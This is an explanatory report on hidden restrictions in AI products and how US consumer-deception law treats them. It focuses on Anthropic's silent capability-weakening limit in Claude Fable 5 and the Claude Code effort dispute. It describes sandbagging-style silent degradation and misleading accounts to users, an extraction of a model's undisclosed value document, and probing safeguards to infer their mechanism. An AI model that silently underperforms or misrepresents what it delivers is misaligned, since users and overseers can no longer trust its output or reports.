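# Hidden Restrictions on AI Behaviour and the Law of Consumer Deception

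## What is a hidden restriction on an AI system?

A hidden restriction is a deliberate limit on what an AI system does for its users, which the developer either does not disclose or mentions only where they are unlikely to notice it. Many limits are not hidden, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent and the user can see that it has declined. The definition covers hidden limits whatever their purpose, which may be to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, to comply with a local law, to hold back a competitor or to earn money from a business partner. The purpose may still matter a good deal to a regulator or a court.

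### How developers shape a model's behaviour

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a large set of numbers (its weights) that a computer uses to produce text piece by piece. The developer sets these numbers through training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large number of documents; in post-training, the developer adjusts the model towards the behaviour it wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the long safety document published with those models, describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in "Claude's constitution". Anthropic has since published that text as *Claude's Constitution* (2026), but users first learned of it by accident. *Claude's new constitution*, by the programmer Willison (2026), describes how Richard Weiss got an earlier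 model, Claude Opus 4.5, to reproduce a long account of its own values that was not in its written instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and later released the full version, which is more than 35,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. Training can make a model follow a rule that does not appear in any written instructions a user might find.

A system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's conversation and that the user does not normally see, is quicker to change than a model's training. When Anthropic's tests showed that its new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and left retraining to later models. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes its own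 system prompt, so a restriction may come from that business and not from the model's maker. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promises never to use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

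Other controls sit outside the model. A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes how the two work together. When a classifier detects a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that looks like distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), the request goes to the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Passing a request from one model to another is called routing. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution, so they catch some harmless requests, but they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, the technical measures meant to prevent dangerous or forbidden use.

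A developer can also intervene inside the model while it processes a request. The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the developer can add a pattern to them, called a steering vector, to push the answer towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds a small set of weights, which the developer can switch on for only some requests. Anthropic named both techniques, along with prompt modification, as ways to make a model less effective at certain work. The online essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full. With any of these methods, the answer still comes from the model the user chose, in its usual form and tone.

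### Four kinds of hidden restriction

An *undisclosed refusal policy* is a developer's unpublished rule about what the model will decline. The policy is undisclosed even if users can see each refusal. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord about withheld repairs, and the chatbot replies that it cannot help. She can see that it refused, but she does not know that the developer has told the model to decline every request about housing disputes, and she could not have found that out before she subscribed.

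*Silent degradation* means deliberately giving a weaker answer while appearing to help normally. AI researchers often call this "sandbagging". For example, a graduate student asks how to make a compound she needs for pesticide research. The developer's safeguard treats the request as weapons-related, so the model gives her a procedure with two steps left vague and presents it as its best effort. She spends a month in the laboratory on a method that cannot work. If the model had refused, she would have asked a colleague on the first day.

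In *silent routing*, the developer passes a request to a different model without telling the user. For example, a subscriber might pay extra for a company's best model and ask it to check the security of his home network, but get an answer from a smaller model under the better model's name. Users may find this very hard to detect from the answer alone. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had been downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and wrote that the work was good enough that only the explicit notice revealed the change.

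*Hidden steering* means shaping answers towards an aim that the user does not know about. For example, a woman asks which savings account would suit her, and the system prompt contains an instruction to favour a bank that pays the developer. The answer may be fluent and accurate in each sentence. The aim can also be ideological. Ideological aims were the main worry of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when it took up the subject in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026).

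The kinds can overlap. Silent routing, like silent degradation, usually produces a weaker answer, but the substitute model performs at its full ability, whereas in silent degradation the developer makes a capable model perform below its ability. A company that has promised customers a particular model breaks that promise by silently routing their requests to another, even when the substitute's answer is good.

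### Errors, outages and capacity limits

Language models also give many bad answers that nobody planned. They hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones, and the servers they run on fail. Companies also ration computing power when they run short. Expecting heavy demand for Fable 5, Anthropic announced at launch that it would remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge separately for further use. That limit applied to subscribers regardless of what they asked. None of these is a hidden restriction, because nobody designed them to change the answer to a particular request.

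The FTC drew a similar line in the policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to the lawyer DiResta's summary in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), incorrect outputs are not necessarily a legal problem on their own. But a company may deceive its customers if it misrepresents how likely errors are, or if errors occur because it designed the system to put other objectives ahead of what users reasonably expect.

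A cap on messages during busy hours is a capacity limit, but if the developer quietly substitutes a cheaper model during those hours and leaves the old name on the screen, that is silent routing, even if the only motive is to save computing power. A false positive, in which a safeguard treats a harmless request as forbidden, is in one sense a mistake, since the developer did not want to restrict the pesticide student. But the developer chose to build the limit and hide its operation, so her case is still a hidden restriction. People like her probably have the strongest complaint, because they did nothing the limit was meant to stop.

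A user who receives a poor answer can rarely tell which of these has happened. The evidence is in the developer's system prompts, classifier settings and records of which model answered.

### Three levels of disclosure

Developers can disclose three kinds of information about a restriction, and can disclose one without the others. *Policy-level notice* is a public statement that the developer restricts a category of requests. *Instance-level notice* is a message telling a user that the developer has restricted a particular answer. *Mechanism detail* is information on how the restriction detects and handles requests, such as the score at which a classifier triggers.

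Suppose a developer states, deep in the safety document for a new model, that the model gives only limited help with autonomous drone navigation. A farmer building a crop-spraying drone asks for navigation code. A classifier mislabels the request as military, and the model returns code that runs but lets the drone drift off course in a side wind. The developer has given policy-level notice of the limit, but no instance-level notice, because no message appeared when the limit was applied. If the farmer had read the document, he would have known that the limit existed but not that it had affected his code. The tenant with the unwritten letter is in the opposite position, since she saw the refusal but nobody had published the rule behind it.

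A restriction like the one on drone code still counts as hidden, because the developer disclosed it where the people it affects were unlikely to look and gave them no notice when it applied. Anthropic did the same with its limit on help with building frontier AI models when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company described the limit in a system card of more than 300 pages and wrote there that it would "not be visible to the user".

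Each level is useful to different people. Policy-level notice helps someone decide whether to buy. OpenAI's rules for its models are one example, and OpenAI also commits to further transparency when it adapts behaviour in significant ways, for instance through system messages or because of local laws. Instance-level notice helps someone who has just received an answer, because they can rephrase the question, try another product or check the answer more carefully. It also lets users report false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says such reports made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and argues that silence removes both the reports and much of the incentive to act on them. Mechanism detail is of little use to an ordinary customer, but an outside auditor would want it, and so would anyone trying to get past the safeguard.

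The levels are not fully separate, because someone who sends a thousand variations of a forbidden request and notes which ones trigger a warning can work out part of the mechanism. This is the main technical argument for withholding instance-level notice, but it is a much weaker argument against publicly stating that a category of requests is restricted.

### Where consumer protection law comes in

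Consumer protection law exists because sellers know far more about their products than buyers do. It aims to let people choose based on accurate information and to stop firms from winning customers by trickery. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception, roughly, means misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection collects complaints, investigates, sues companies and writes rules. States have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, enforced by their attorneys general, who are their chief legal officers. The technology policy group TechFreedom notes in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that Section 5 does not expressly displace these state laws, which remain valid unless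 they conflict with federal law so much that both cannot stand.

The main European Union law on consumer deception is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which aims to align national laws against practices that harm consumers' economic interests. It covers conduct before, during and after a transaction, according to the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page. This matters when the seller can alter a service long after the customer has paid. National authorities enforce the directive. They can order a trader to correct a website or accept its commitment to change a practice, according to the European Commission's *Consumer Protection Cooperation Network* page. The Commission, the EU's executive, coordinates large cross-border cases but, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger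 online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), cannot currently enforce the rules directly.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to investigate the largest cases itself and to fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to its *Consumer protection cooperation regulation* page. A companion proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would replace the UCPD with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies directly in every member state. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes, the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the UCPD remains the law for now.

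Section 5 and the UCPD long predate chatbots built on large language models, but they apply to AI because they govern how traders treat customers, whatever the product. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in September 2024 that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books" (Insurance Journal, 2024), and the FTC has kept to that view under her successor. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also leaves consumer law in place. Under *Recital 45*, as published by the European Commission, the Act should not affect practices that consumer protection law already prohibits.

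American enforcement shows the limits of this reach. DiResta describes an FTC order against Workado, which allegedly advertised its detector of AI-written text as trained on broad material when the underlying model had learned mainly to classify academic writing. In December 2025, by contrast, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool customers could have used to fake product reviews. The agency found no valid case because it had not alleged that Rytr itself produced deceptive marketing or knew that its users would break the law. A hidden restriction is closer to the Workado case, because the developer decides both what the product does and what to tell customers about it.

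This raises two questions, whether a developer that hides a restriction breaks these laws as they stand, and whether hiding one should be unlawful, given that some safety measures may work only while they stay confidential. The answer to each depends on which of the three levels of disclosure is at issue, because a law could require a developer to publish its policy, or to notify each affected user, and still let it keep the workings of the safeguard confidential.

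## Which hidden restrictions have come to light?

Anthropic's limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5 is probably the best-documented hidden restriction. The company described the limit in writing on the day it launched the model, replaced it within days and recorded the replacement, so the main facts are not in dispute. Less is clear about a case earlier that spring, in which users accused Anthropic of quietly making its programming tool, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic answered that it had told them about the change.

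### The launch post and the system card

Fable 5 was the first model the general public could use from Anthropic's top tier, which sits above its Opus models. In April the company had offered an earlier model in that tier, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security specialists and providers of critical software. It said a wider release would have to wait for stronger safeguards.

In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas "covered by the classifiers", and gave its reasons for each. For the time being, most requests about biology or chemistry would go to the older model Opus 4.8, whether or not they were dangerous. The company wrote of all these diversions, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

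Anthropic also wrote in the post that, in sessions with no fallback to Opus, Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5", the version it reserves for vetted partners. Anyone who read only the post would have concluded that an answer without a fallback notice came from Fable 5 at its full capability.

The exception was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* points out. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, which is in section 1.5, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* preserves the original. In the original passage, the company announced "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier LLMs (the most advanced large language models). Its three examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines, building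 the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing specialised chips for machine learning.

Anthropic then said that this limit, unlike the others, would be invisible to users. The model would still answer, but the company would weaken its answers by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic expected little other change in the model's behaviour. This was silent degradation, and only readers who reached page 13 had policy-level notice of it.

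The company gave two reasons. It feared speeding up rival developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also said its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would reach the people most willing to break those terms.

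The consumer terms do contain such a ban, and it is very broad. As quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the clause covers developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". A customer would learn from such a ban what she may not do, but not that the product might answer her badly without telling her if the company suspected her of doing it.

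Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had a much larger share of their own traffic affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers, each generated an average amount of traffic and together accounted for all the affected traffic, the share would have been about 30%. They probably generated more than average, which would lower the figure, but a laboratory that builds models could still have run into the limit every day.

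The estimate also covers only how often the safeguard would act. The original passage included no estimate of how often it would act on the wrong people. Anthropic's only promise about such errors was to keep improving the precision of its detection after launch.

### Testing before launch

Anthropic prototyped the limit before launch. In the card's section on model welfare, the company describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, along with what looked like distress. It then tracked signs of distress during development, in both the model's output and its internal activity, and found no increase in the version it launched.

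Anthropic also gave Claude models its internal documentation on the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Whether or not a model can have preferences, the passage shows that the company built more than one version, wrote internal papers about the project and measured its side effects. It decided to hide the limit from users as part of the same process.

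### The critics

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours of the release. It started with the paragraph in the system card. Goldman does not report that anyone had noticed weaker answers, and users had little to compare on the new model's first day, with so few requests affected.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought it supported the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried, so the technology would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam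 Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined the model "becoming a bit dumb" when asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease.

These critics objected to different things. Howard and Neyshabur opposed keeping the capability from other researchers at all, so a notice on the screen would not have met their objection. Lambert's fuller critique, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepts that Anthropic had the power to impose the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, though it finds them frustrating, and treats the concealed limit as the damaging part. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* is more favourable to the company. It holds that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons were commercial, and that its serious mistake was to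 do so without telling the user.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, written the day after the launch, focuses on the doubt the secrecy created. Much technical safety research, such as work on how models behave internally, uses the same tools and code as frontier development. The author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, and this made them extremely reluctant to use Fable. The reactions of one person's friends on a single day are little evidence of how many customers held back, but they do show how a limit on 0.03% of traffic could deter people it never affected, because they couldn't rule it out.

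The essay also calls the launch post's omission "quite misleading", because the post listed the restricted areas and promised notice but left out the one area without notice. Its author saw no Anthropic employee respond publicly to the criticism in those first 24 hours.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote about how far Fable outperformed other public models and did not dwell on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had announced the previous month that he was joining Anthropic, praised the release but conceded that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

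### The apology and the replacement

Anthropic backed down on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces that statement and a longer one from the company's account for developers. From that week, requests flagged by the safeguard would go to Opus 4.8, and users would see this every time. Businesses using the model through its programming interface (API) would receive a reason for each refusal.

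The longer statement also explained why Anthropic had hidden the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes time to make one robust enough. The company could aim an invisible one more narrowly, which let it launch quickly with very few false positives. It now thought hiding the limit had been the wrong choice: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Part of the explanation is a security argument, which later sections examine. The rest is about timing, since Anthropic claimed only that a good visible safeguard would have taken longer to build, not that it was impossible.

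The company stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals. A spokesperson warned Fortune that making the restriction visible might mean more false positives for users while the company refined its classifiers.

Anthropic also gave Fortune a reason that does not appear in the original section 1.5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company as saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising chips that adversaries have developed. The card's explanation referred to the pace of AI development and to rivals with weaker safeguards. The two explanations are compatible,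 but a customer who read the card on launch day would have had an incomplete account of the limit's purpose.

On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card. According to its changelog, section 1.5 now describes "a safeguard that triggers fallback to an Opus model", and the company removed a footnote on the alignment properties of models running under the earlier version. The official document no longer contains the original wording of section 1.5, so the copies that bloggers made on the first day matter as evidence.

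The company announced a fix and revised the card within 48 hours, though commentators often describe the problem itself as fixed in that time. The company said only that the new behaviour would start "this week", with one part of the API to follow a few days later. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, possibly before the change was complete. Either way, the hidden version probably served the public for a few days at most.

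### A common error about what the model did

Several press accounts misdescribe the original limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that when a researcher used Fable 5 to build her own AI, the program "would default to a less capable model". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* likewise reports that researchers had found the model quietly rerouting requests to a lesser one. The original section 1.5 contradicts both: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The reporters most likely confused the original limit with its replacement, which does send requests to Opus 4.8. Goldman correctly described the original limit as a deliberately weakened answer from Fable itself.

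The mistake turns silent degradation into silent routing. Had these accounts been right, the researcher would at least have received Opus 4.8's best work.

### The restriction in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The visible form of the limit on frontier development is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists it for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It covers a "narrow set" of tasks, and the examples now include writing low-level software for certain non-standard chips, which fits the national-security reason the company gave in June. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, a newer model than the original fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation.

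Businesses that build on the model get more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a refusal with a category, such as "frontier_llm", and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger that category. The API passes a blocked request to another model only if the business sets that up. The response then names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. Those responses don't carry the mark, although a program can still read the model's name from them.

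All of this information goes to the business, and its customers learn of a switch only if the business tells them. A restriction that Anthropic discloses in full can therefore still be hidden from the person typing the question.

Anthropic charges for visibly blocked requests in the frontier development category, even when the model has produced no output, and it bills the substitute's answer separately. It says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It also says that, as of September 2026, this category has one of its lowest false positive rates, but it publishes no figures to support this. If that is true, then within about three months of the launch Anthropic had a visible safeguard that made few mistakes by its own standards, and it no longer had its main practical reason for hiding the first one.

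### Claude Code in spring 2026

In the dispute over Claude Code, by contrast, users noticed a change in behaviour first and then looked for its cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported in April that many developers found that Claude followed instructions less well, took too many shortcuts and made more mistakes in complicated work. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, compared the tool's behaviour over several weeks. It found that from late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away, and users had to step in more often. Laurenzo linked this to the model reasoning less, and concluded that Claude had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

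Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, confirmed part of this. In early February Anthropic had let its Opus 4.6 model set the amount of reasoning for each task. In early March it lowered the default "effort" setting to medium, which reduces the number of tokens the model uses on a request. Cherny said users had complained that Claude used too many, and that a pop-up in Claude Code had told them of the change. A spokesperson added that the change was listed in the changelog, the list of updates. Many users still complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to it. Claude Code users could raise the setting, but people who paid for the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app or of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not.

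Critics and some competitors suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving it by giving customers worse performance. The company had suffered outages and tightened its limits at peak hours, which made the theory plausible, but Nolan found no direct proof. Anthropic said that it does not degrade its models to manage demand, and Cherny denied that it had deliberately weakened the model. He offered to test a high default for business customers, even though it would use more tokens and take longer.

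The lower default fits the timing of Laurenzo's findings, but it cannot explain every complaint. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to the maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy". Cherny also argued that Laurenzo had misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning, so a drop in what they could see did not mean the model was reasoning less. He may well have been right, but the change also removed one of the few ways outsiders could check whether the model was reasoning as much as before.

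Claude Code is at best a borderline case. The lower setting applied to everyone who kept the default, whatever they asked. If the pop-up appeared as Cherny described, the company also gave notice where users would look. The case comes closest to a hidden restriction for users who never saw a notice and could not change the setting.

Outsiders had evidence from a paragraph in a published document in one episode and from a marked change in a tool they used every day in the other. A developer that wrote nothing down and slightly weakened only a small share of answers would leave neither kind of evidence. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common hidden restrictions are.

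| Case | Kind | Level of disclosure | How it came to light | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, original limit on frontier AI development (launched 9 June 2026) | Silent degradation | Policy-level notice on page 13 of the system card, absent from the launch post; no instance-level notice | Readers found the passage in the system card within hours | Apologised on 10 June and replaced the hidden limit with a visible one |
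| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, replacement limit | Visible routing or refusal; can be hidden from the customers of businesses that do not pass on the notice | Policy-level notice on help pages; instance-level notice in Anthropic's apps and to businesses using the API | Anthropic announced it | Keeps the limit in force and says its false positive rate is among the lowest of its safeguards |
| Claude Code, lower default effort (March 2026) | Borderline; closest to silent degradation | Changelog entry and pop-up, according to Anthropic; many users said the company had not highlighted the change | Users noticed worse results, and one published an analysis | Confirmed the lower default, denied deliberate degradation and offered to test a higher default for business customers |

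## When is silence deceptive under US law?

American law does not require a seller to tell customers everything about a product. Section 5 does not define deception, and for decades lawyers had to work out the rules from individual cases. The FTC (1983) drew those cases together in a letter to a congressional committee, now known as the Deception Statement, over two commissioners' dissent. The letter is not a statute, but the agency still uses it, and a federal appeals court has cited it with approval (Fair, 2019).

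### The three-part test for deception

The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about a material point. A point is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The agency does not have to show that the practice actually misled or injured anyone.

A seller states an express claim outright, so its meaning is clear from the words. Consumers infer an implied claim from the words, pictures and setting together, so the FTC looks at the "net impression" of the whole advertisement or transaction. The label on Listerine mouthwash, for example, had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that buyers would read the two lines together to mean that Listerine could prevent or cure colds.

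The FTC can sometimes find an implied claim just by reading the advertisement. Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. That was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, according to a case summary by LSD.Law. The FTC relied mainly on its own interpretation of the campaign, not on consumer surveys, and found that it implied a slice had as much calcium as the milk. In 1992, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the FTC's order against Kraft.

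*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), a lawyer's response to the agency's proposal on AI steering, points out that Kraft lets the FTC find an implied claim without outside evidence only where the claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisement. Otherwise the FTC needs surveys, expert opinion, testimony or other outside evidence of what consumers understood. Sayyed traces this approach back to *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984), in which the FTC ordered the company to state in its advertising that Aspercreme, its pain-relief cream, contained no aspirin. The name "Aspercreme" clearly suggests aspirin, but it is much less clear what a buyer would infer from an AI company's slogan about limits she has never heard of.

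The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, and ignores outlandish misreadings. In one case it observed that a few people may believe all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, but that a baker who uses the name does not deceive them. A claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. It allows for terminally ill patients' hopes when a company sells them a cure, and for doctors' training when a company advertises a prescription drug to them. If a company sold an AI programming tool to professional developers, the FTC would take into account what they know, including that language models make mistakes.

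The FTC generally does not challenge puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Sayyed puts AI slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" in this category. Context can change the result, however. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase made a series of grossly exaggerated claims about reception more believable.

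The FTC presumes that express claims, and implied claims the seller meant to make, are material, meaning that they matter to buyers. It generally presumes the same of information about safety, cost or a product's central characteristics, and of any omitted fact that the seller knew, or should have known, an ordinary consumer would need. The seller can try to rebut these presumptions. For other implied claims, the agency promises "special caution" and may look for evidence of materiality, such as buyers paying more for a product with the advertised feature.

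A fact can also be material because it affects what customers do after they buy. The FTC once charged Volkswagen with giving inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, though the instructions didn't affect whether anyone bought the car. This matters for hidden restrictions because many users would subscribe to an AI service even if they knew it weakened a few answers. The pesticide student in the earlier example might have subscribed too, but she would have checked the procedure before spending a month on it.

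The FTC does not need to prove that a seller intended to deceive, and a good motive is no defence. Sayyed, who criticises much of the agency's AI proposal, agrees that a company cannot defend misleading conduct by showing that it acted for reputational, political or compliance reasons. Deception law therefore treats a developer that secretly weakens answers to stop terrorists the same as one that does so to save money. Evidence of intent can still help the agency, because the FTC presumes that consumers could reasonably draw the meaning the seller intended.

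### Half-truths, misleading silence and pure omissions

The FTC's fullest account of when silence is deceptive comes from a case against International Harvester, which made petrol tractors with the fuel tank above and behind the engine. Heat could build up pressure in the tank, and if the driver loosened the cap, fuel could shoot twenty feet into the air, fall back on him and catch fire. The company made about 1.3 million of these tractors, and over more than 40 years the accidents burned at least eleven people and killed one. By 1963 it knew enough that it should have warned its customers. It added a line to the manuals for new tractors telling drivers not to remove the cap from a hot or running engine, but did not explain what could happen. It did not send a full warning until 1980, when it wrote to about 630,000 customers.

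In *International Harvester Company* (1984), the FTC held that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive. It reached this result by distinguishing three situations.

A seller tells a *half-truth* when it makes a statement but leaves out a fact needed to correct the impression the statement gives. The makers of Geritol, a tonic containing vitamins and iron, advertised that it relieved tiredness but left out that most tired people are not short of vitamins or iron. Sellers of baldness cures failed to mention that most baldness is hereditary and does not respond to treatment.

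In *misleading silence*, the seller says nothing on the point, but the circumstances amount to a false claim. The product's appearance may create the false impression, as when a company sold imitation wood made of paper. Buyers' basic expectations of that type of product, which the FTC called "irreducible minimum performance standards", may also create one. Its example was a new car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour. Buyers assume that any car can keep up on a highway, so the maker would have to tell them that this one could not. The agency had used similar reasoning to act against publishers that sold abridged books without saying so. Anyone who offers goods for sale implies that they are reasonably fit for their intended use and free of gross safety hazards.

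A *pure omission* occurs when a seller says nothing about a subject and nothing in the circumstances gives the silence a meaning. The FTC does not treat this as deceptive, even if buyers hold a false belief that matters to them. The agency gave two reasons. First, consumers can be wrong about an unlimited number of things, and some may care about the sodium in canned beans or the canner's policy on trade with Chile. Advertisements that corrected every possible mistake would be unreadable. Second, pure omissions do not generally reflect a deliberate act by the seller, so the agency could not assume that forcing disclosure would do more good than harm. It wanted to weigh costs and benefits first, which is part of the test for unfairness but not the test for deception.

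The tractors fell into this last class because accidents were rare. Fewer than one in 100,000 had injured anyone in this way, so the FTC concluded that the tractors were still reasonably fit for use.

Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that the company had acted unfairly but rejected the new category. In her view, silence is deceptive whenever buyers need the missing fact to correct a reasonable false belief and that fact is material, whether or not the seller created the belief. She pointed out that the FTC had brought cases over pure omissions for decades without causing a flood of disclaimers. She called the point about deliberate acts "simply wrong" because companies sell products deliberately and create expectations by selling them.

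Bailey was probably right about deliberateness, because International Harvester had known of the danger for about 17 years before it gave an effective warning. But her view did not prevail. In 2017 the FTC's acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, wrote that the 1984 framework "remains in place today" (*Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*). California's law on omissions can lead to a different result.

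### Why these categories decide most hidden-restriction cases

A developer that hides a restriction usually says nothing about it rather than lying outright. Whether that silence is deceptive depends on what the developer's other statements and the product itself lead users to believe.

Silent routing is often the easiest kind to challenge. If the screen names one model while another writes the answer, the developer has made a false statement. Silent degradation is closer to the abridged book, because the user receives something that looks complete although part of it is missing. An undisclosed refusal policy is the most likely to be a pure omission. The tenant who asked for help with her landlord saw a refusal, and nothing on her screen was false. She would have a stronger case if the company had advertised help with "any letter you need to write". Whether hidden steering is deceptive depends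 heavily on how the company describes its product. A company tells a half-truth if it calls its savings adviser independent while the adviser favours a paying bank, but there is more room for dispute if the product is a general chatbot and the company has never claimed it is independent.

The FTC's reasons for excusing pure omissions apply poorly to hidden restrictions. A canner may have no idea that a customer cares about Chile, but a developer designs its own restriction and decides not to mention it. The developer can also disclose the restriction without guessing every mistaken belief consumers might hold. These differences are a good argument for treating hidden restrictions more strictly, but they do not settle the matter under existing cases. International Harvester's silence was hardly accidental either, and the FTC still classed it as a pure omission. Every AI model also reflects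 thousands of design choices, and a duty to list them all would make advertisements unreadable.

A later case about hidden software shows how uncertain the middle category is. Lenovo sold laptops with a preinstalled program, VisualDiscovery, that placed itself between users and the websites they visited to insert advertisements. This disabled an important browser security feature. Lenovo settled with the FTC (2017) and 32 state attorneys general. The two commissioners who wrote separately, Ohlhausen and Terrell McSweeny, agreed that Lenovo had deceived buyers by not properly disclosing the interception.

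McSweeny and Ohlhausen disagreed about the program's other effects. It inserted pop-up advertisements on shopping sites and cut download speeds by almost 25%. In her statement, printed in the Federal Register (2017), McSweeny argued that silence about these effects was deceptive too, because they altered "the very internet experience for which most consumers buy a computer". Ohlhausen thought them irritating but not serious enough to make the software unfit for its purpose. She wrote that people expect advertising software to be intrusive, and that Lenovo had at least disclosed that there would be advertisements. Both commissioners were applying the same sentence from International Harvester, about minimum performance standards. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2017) notes that both quoted it.

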